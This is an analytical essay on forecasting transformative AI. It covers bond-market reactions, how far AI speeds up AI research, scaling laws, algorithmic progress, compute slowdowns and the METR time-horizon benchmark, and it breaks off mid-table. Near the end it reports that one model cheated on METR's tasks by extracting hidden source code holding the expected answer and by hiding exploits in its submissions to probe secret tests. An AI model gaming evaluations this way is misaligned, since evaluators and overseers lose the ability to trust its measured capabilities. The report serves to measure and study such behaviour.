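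The evidence on how bonds react to AI news doesn't fit the simple rule. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Taken literally, the rule implies that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi mention other possible explanations, including Maresca's and the idea that AI growth would make government debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell from their data what investors think it will do.

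A rise in rates would be no easier to interpret, because companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up whether or not explosive growth follows, and so do government deficits. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the rise of about one percentage point since 2020 in the American natural rate, the real rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. It adds up the rate's movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, 26 AI releases and the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases, and it also drifted down around the Fed's meetings.

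Most of the increase therefore remains unexplained. An increase of one percentage point is about what Chow and colleagues' model predicts if investors see a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

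## The case for watching how far AI speeds up AI research

Growth statistics and bond prices could miss a change that began inside a few AI companies. If AI takes over part of AI research, its successors arrive sooner and can take over more of that research. Some forecasters therefore rank the speed-up of AI research above every other indicator.

They argue that past trends in compute and capability come from years in which people did nearly all the research. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace, but the pace doubles every year. The first year brings one year's worth of progress, so someone extending the old trend would then expect to wait another nine years. The milestone would arrive in less than two and a half. Economic indicators might change little in the meantime, because a company could use its best systems for its own research before selling them.

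Ajeya Cotra, who forecast from compute in 2020, now gives great weight to the possibility of AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within a year. Whether it compounds matters a great deal, because if the pace doubled once and then stayed there, a ten-year wait would shrink only to five.

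Anthropic's safety policy includes a version of this indicator. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### Uplift and speed-up

Uplift is how many times more a worker or team produces with AI tools than without them. AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress as a whole runs than it would without AI's help, and it can be far smaller than uplift.

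Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains part of the difference. Imagine a research project that takes 100 days, half of them spent on work that AI can make ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days, the rest still takes 50, and the project takes 55. AI has made half of the research ten times faster and the whole only 1.8 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. When s is very large, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work then doubles the speed, automating 90% gives a factor of 10, and automating 99% gives a factor of 100. Going from 90% to 99% is worth as much as going from nothing to 90%.

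Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and AI tools do not directly supply more of those. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), assumes that research output is proportional to

labour^α × compute^ζ

The ranges Kwa chose imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, doubling research labour raises output by only 15%, and raising output 1.7-fold takes 14 times the labour. AI that made a company's research 1.7 times faster would therefore have to add much more to its research labour than AI that made each of its staff 1.7 times more productive.

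Research output accounts for only part of AI progress, because larger training runs also contribute. If software and hardware contributed equally, doubling the pace of software research would speed up overall progress by 50%.

### When acceleration sustains itself

In most fields, ideas get harder to find. Steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research effort. AI could be different because AI systems can do some of the research.

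In a July note, METR (2026) asks how strong this feedback is, to judge whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. It focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for progress without humans.

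Automating all AI research would not guarantee this. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind METR's note, show that it might not, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

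return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research falls as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. At that value, doubling research effort would eventually double algorithmic efficiency.

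For the last quantity they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimate implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must in turn double the research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

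Nobody has properly measured the middle quantity. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic engineers reported over a gain of 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think the engineers overestimated, and labour is only one input to research, so the true average was probably lower. The effect per point was also probably rising. If it rose steeply towards the end, the average would understate the effect of the next point, which is what matters for the future.

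The threshold is no more certain. It is based on a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If the later estimate is right and research effort grew as assumed, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. So the paper's conclusion that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself depends on which estimate is used. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

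An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Other improvements have limits of their own. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons, so a year of very fast progress wouldn't prove that the next year will be faster still.

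### The limit set by experiments

The most debated bottleneck is compute for experiments. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI gave a company ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a tenth of the compute.

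How much limited compute slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers may choose more informative experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. In the production function from Davidson's model, ρ reflects how easily labour can substitute for compute. With these as the only two inputs, equally weighted, unlimited labour and fixed compute would raise research output about 100-fold if ρ were −0.15, but only 1.4-fold if ρ were −2.

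In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from differences in the relative prices of labour and compute. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the result as inconclusive. As an easy partial remedy, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

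More chips for experiments wouldn't remove every hardware limit. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a company could discover them faster than it could build the data centres to exploit them. Higher earnings would eventually pay for those data centres, as in GATE, but that feedback loop is slower.

METR's July note concludes that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's later investigation of Anthropic also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is useful evidence about the present, but a bottleneck that will appear when AI does 90% of the research may not be visible when it does half.

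### From effective compute to the Automated Coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses the feedback loop to forecast dates. It starts with projections of compute and human research labour, then calculates the share of coding tasks that AI can do from effective compute.

That share follows an S-shaped curve, which levels off at 105% by default so that AI can do all the coding at some finite level of capability. Before then, the model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents with a ρ of about −2, so the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. The combined coding labour and the compute for experiments determine how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop repeats.

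After the Automated Coder milestone, when AI can replace the company's software engineers, further progress in the model depends on a different skill, "research taste", which is roughly the ability to choose the right experiments. Research speeds up further as AI's taste becomes superhuman. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestones after that are AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

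The model has 33 parameters but omits AI's effects on the wider economy and on chip design and production, which would speed up the later stages. It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which may be too optimistic.

The model's least certain input is the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. The first version derived this from METR's time horizon. Users had to choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need and decide whether each doubling of the horizon would take less effort than the one before. According to Kwa, changing only the second assumption could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049.

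### Adding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced two alternatives to the time horizon. They favour coding uplift, and they explain it with a simple model that has just three parameters. The model tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI is no help at all, and assumes that this excess grows exponentially:

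months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these guesses, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

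This avoids choosing a task length, but it requires a reliable estimate of today's uplift. The same formula gives September 2027 if uplift is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported. It gives May 2029 if uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it.

The full model uses uplift slightly differently. Its coding module has three settings: uplift today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do them all. Under the time-horizon method, the user chooses that level from the horizon trend. Under the uplift method, the user instead enters how fast uplift is growing, and the model calculates the level and the date AI reaches it.

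The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch index. The user then guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first achieves an Automated Coder. AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, so it measures coding ability less directly than the time horizon does.

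Each forecaster assigned weights to the three methods, with the most on uplift, and the model combined the results. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I would discount this agreement, some of which may be built in:

 the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

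### How the dates moved during 2026

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

New measurements explain only part of the change in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland's to 4.5, after METR revised its data and tested new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that judgment alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

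The forecasters also disagree widely about how late the Automated Coder could arrive, which their medians don't show. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to imply that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

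Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The December 2025 version had also put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, in significant part because it projected less help from AI before that point.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But so few simulations matched that the model's structure may be wrong, which filtering can't fix. They looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The case for 2027 still depends heavily on a single report about one company.

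### Kwa's eight parameters

In February 2026, Kwa built a smaller model to test how much of the AI Futures Model's conclusion would hold under simpler and more cautious assumptions. It has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It assumes that AI never automates all of the research, that automated tasks can't substitute for the remaining ones, and that research taste isn't a separate skill. However, it also assumes that labour can substitute for compute slightly more easily than in the AI Futures Model, which favours earlier dates.

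The share of AI research that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute:

f = σ(v × ln(E / E½))

Here σ is the S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons, E is effective compute, E½ is the value of E at which AI can do half the research, and v sets how quickly automation increases with capability.

A rough calculation shows where the dates come from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the research in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. With values in the middle of both ranges, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in late 2031. The full model also includes slower compute growth after 2029, which delays automation, and AI's help with research, which speeds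 it up. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

That date is later than the AI Futures Project's, but it is for a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which covers only programming. By 2035, most of Kwa's simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output, which Kwa calls clearly transformative. Only a combination of slow automation and steeply diminishing returns pushed the date beyond 2036. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

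"Any reasonable model" is a strong claim to base on about 15 hours' work. Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses and says that testing the model on earlier data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model may also be too cautious, since its middle values imply that AI would be raising research output only about 1.2-fold in November 2026, well below the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic.

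### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

The speed-up in research is visible mostly from inside AI companies. They know how much of their research AI does, but they have commercial reasons to hide the details and may have reasons to exaggerate.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers still can't fully check its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The estimated acceleration also runs from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

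Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much of their research budgets companies spend running AI models to do research. Without such figures, outsiders might not learn that research had accelerated until much better models appeared, and a capability index would show that anyway.

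### Faster AI research in an untransformed world

AI could become excellent at improving AI without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback loop to run. AI may therefore advance rapidly in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and slowly elsewhere.

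Even AI research may be messier than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A narrow acceleration might still spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise benchmarks could, for instance, discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in almost any occupation. Lifland and colleagues expect the gap to be short, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

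Even if AI became broadly capable, delays in the economy would remain. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. AI research could therefore accelerate for years without AI becoming transformative, if transformative AI is defined by explosive growth.

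## Does a given amount of compute reliably buy a given capability?

Compute forecasts, from Cotra's to the AI Futures Model, all assume that a given amount of effective compute produces a given level of capability. This assumption combines three relationships: more compute lowers a model's training loss, lower loss raises its benchmark scores, and higher scores go with greater general ability. The relationship between compute and loss has proved much steadier than the other two.

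### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls as the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude as the models grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most widely used form:

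loss = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other letters to the results of training runs. ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training takes about 6 × p × d FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. With the best choice, the loss above ε is proportional to

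compute^(−ικ/(ι + κ))

If ι and κ are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above ε. The next tenfold increase removes about 29% of what is left.

The form of the law has held up better than its numbers. Kaplan's team concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early language models on too little text. In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, named after their model, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

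Small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them against a model with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and even their largest model is tiny compared with leading models.

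### From loss to benchmark scores

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on any particular test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results on a test of conversational questions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of such scores as a challenge.

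Some of this irregularity comes from studying models with too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but another group whose losses varied more did.

Loss is also a better guide when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. The advantage of a lower loss can survive later training. In chess experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, across a thousandfold range of compute, models with stronger initial training stayed ahead of others of the same size after fine-tuning on puzzles. But developers keep changing their data, so forecasters looking ten years ahead can't assume it will stay the same.

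### From scores to general ability

Combining many benchmarks smooths out much of the irregularity. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number per model predicted results well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores (an average R² of 0.81). Models still specialise, though. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Developers therefore partly choose which skills they get from their compute.

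High scores may also overstate a model's usefulness at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Ho and colleagues also measured how capability changes with compute directly, without going through loss. They used three families of Llama models, Meta's openly available language models, because the models within each family share the same algorithms and data. Capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

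C = k × ln F + b

With the quality of the algorithms and data held constant, the gain in capability from ten times the training compute ranged from 0.28 units for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 units for Llama 2. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the same tenfold increase was equivalent to about six months of progress for Llama 3.1 and ten months for Llama 2. With only four models in each family, part of that difference may be noise.

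### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the rise in capability, subtracting the part that extra compute explains and attributing the rest to better algorithms. If they misjudge the benefit of compute, their estimate of algorithmic progress will also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to the way economists estimate total factor productivity.

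Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast compute requirements fall is sensitive to the value of k. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 units a year. With the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. With Llama 2's k the factor is four, and with Llama 3.1's it is twenty.

The compute saved by a better algorithm also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The paper's extrapolation to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a saving of about 77 times.

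When a new design's efficiency advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which design is the baseline. For example, a design might be 10 times as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and 100 times as efficient in large ones. A company that adopts it and then trains ever larger models, without any new ideas, will seem to make steady algorithmic progress compared with the old design but none compared with the new one.

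Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose effect depends on size: the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of data and parameters. All the other changes contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

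The rate also varies with the difficulty of the task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models that reached a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. These falls partly reflect cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked at openly available models, which face the most competition, and removed the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

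In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because it also includes better data. Some estimates include post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and others leave it out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes it, and looks at the least compute any developer has used to reach a given capability. This gives by far the highest estimate. The calculation leaves out proprietary models whose training compute isn't known well enough. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, its author argues that this omission probably makes the estimate too low.

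Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several of the lower estimates, including one from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on language models. The full range is very wide:

| Source | What became more efficient | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on size | 1.1-fold |
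| Ho and others (2024) | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running open models at a fixed science score, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a fixed capability on many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest training run to match a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates seem to agree that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. But one is about training, another is about the cost of running models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei. All three could be right, or their agreement could be a coincidence.

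This uncertainty matters a great deal for whether AI progress can sustain itself by speeding up AI research. Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are so poor.

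### What reasoning models changed

Before 2024, a forecaster could treat training compute as a rough summary of a model's resources. Reasoning models made that summary less reliable. Developers trained them with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes, and the finished models used much more compute on each problem.

Capability began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI found no similar jump in the training compute of leading language models, which it estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* concludes that companies got the extra progress "essentially 'for free'", because reinforcement learning improved models while using a fraction of total training compute.

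The essay predicted that this boost would fade in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can increase that amount tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The argument is sound, but the timing is uncertain. Epoch's index showed no lasting slowdown by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the projected range.

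The effect of test-time compute is easier to isolate, because an evaluator can vary it without changing the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at the UK AI Security Institute with 12 models and seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They let models read and write far more text than usual and submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit per attempt from the usual 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 5 million.

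Scores on several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, kept rising as compute budgets grew well past the usual limits. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may increasingly understate progress. In some trials, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which few people could give them in real work. McFadyen and colleagues also ran trials without this feedback, and repeated submissions still raised scores on every benchmark in their main experiment.

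Spending more to run models explains much of the recent progress on some tests. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller in competition mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making each attempt more expensive.

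A forecaster who wants to include test-time compute then has to decide how to measure it. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. The agent figure reflects memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. An agent working through a long task must keep retrieving what it has already read and written, so a chip with faster memory can run more agents even if it performs no more FLOP per second. If both rates lasted two years, computing capacity would grow about 7-fold and agent capacity 21-fold. Both measures are valid, but a forecast of how many AI researchers a company could run would differ threefold depending on which one was used.

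### How large the errors are

Defenders of compute forecasts can reply that these errors are small compared with the growth of compute. Epoch AI (2025) notes that its index covers models whose training compute differs by a factor of 100,000. With Ho and colleagues' average k, that factor corresponds to 1.9 units of capability, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold, so a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves a forecast by only eight months. With threefold algorithmic progress, the same error moves it by ten months.

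There is also direct evidence that compute explains most of the difference between strong and weak models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 77% of the best model's benchmark performance in 2022–2023 to scale, and 88% in the period to early 2025. The later figure is for GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, so it provides little evidence about the shift to reasoning models.

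The same analysis found large differences in efficiency between individual models. In one version, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 186 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two rival models is stronger, although it is a good guide when comparing generations of models.

Effective compute ranks models better, but partly because it is based on measured capability. A fairer test is to compare models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, log time horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute. After they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of data and parameters, the line fitted very well (R² = 0.95). They still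 saw some sign of levelling off at the top of the range, and didn't consider the evidence decisive.

So the defence works for forecasts that span many orders of magnitude, provided that compute keeps growing quickly.

### If compute growth slows

With a model that includes compute, forecasters can make at least a conditional forecast of what would happen if companies bought fewer chips, which they can't do by extrapolating a capability trend.

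Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. A slowdown therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If companies keep dividing their compute in the same proportions, then

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

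If compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate on a log scale is halved, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown begins.

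The rule leaves out research labour, whether human or artificial, so under it AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. The faster progress after 2024 also counts against the rule, because growth in the time horizon sped up while growth in compute did not. Another new training method could similarly offset a slowdown in compute growth. But if new algorithms only help in larger training runs, capabilities could eventually stagnate once training compute stopped growing, as in an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

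Growth in training compute could plausibly slow because it has been outpacing the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with 5-fold for leading training runs. Developers can close that gap for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute is probably used by others. After that, total AI computing capacity would have to grow faster, and companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If growth in training compute fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic rate would drop by about 43%.

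The leading companies' budgets showed little sign of this by November 2026, when Epoch AI put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Pressure may appear first in the price of running agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that compute for agents' long tasks is likely to run short soon, though more efficient models would make the shortage less severe.

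The effect on a forecast depends heavily on how soon the milestone would otherwise arrive. Suppose that compute growth halves at the start of 2028 and that the time horizon follows Whitfill and colleagues' rule. Applied to the two METR trends, this gives:

| Target at 50% success | Doubling every 196 days | With slowdown | Doubling every 131 days | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | August 2028 | March 2029 | September 2027 | no change |
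| One work-year | June 2030 | December 2032 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ten work-years | April 2032 | July 2036 | February 2030 | April 2032 |

On the faster trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown began. If that is enough to automate AI research, the supply of chips in 2028 should matter little, but if transformation requires projects of ten work-years, the slowdown should delay it by two to four years.

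## Can the task-length trend still be measured and extended?

Forecasting a one-month time horizon by September 2027 requires an accurate measurement of today's best models and a good reason to choose a particular curve. During 2026 the leading models outgrew METR's tasks, and critics showed that several curves fit the same data. Many people take METR's chart to supply both the measurement and the reason, and the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

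### The suite runs out of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks that METR was using in early 2026 take people 16 hours or more. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Suppose two agents have true horizons of 16 and 32 hours. If their success rates fall with task length at the average slope for METR's tasks, the first should succeed on 50% of attempts at 16-hour tasks and the second on about 65%. Over five such tasks, the difference is less than one extra success, which chance can easily hide. Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, because an agent's results on the same task tend to agree.

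The problem was already visible in February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the benchmark nearly saturated. It had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. Other evaluators have reached the same limit. METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that in recent tests without a token cap, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate".

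### Three horizons for one model

In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

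| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
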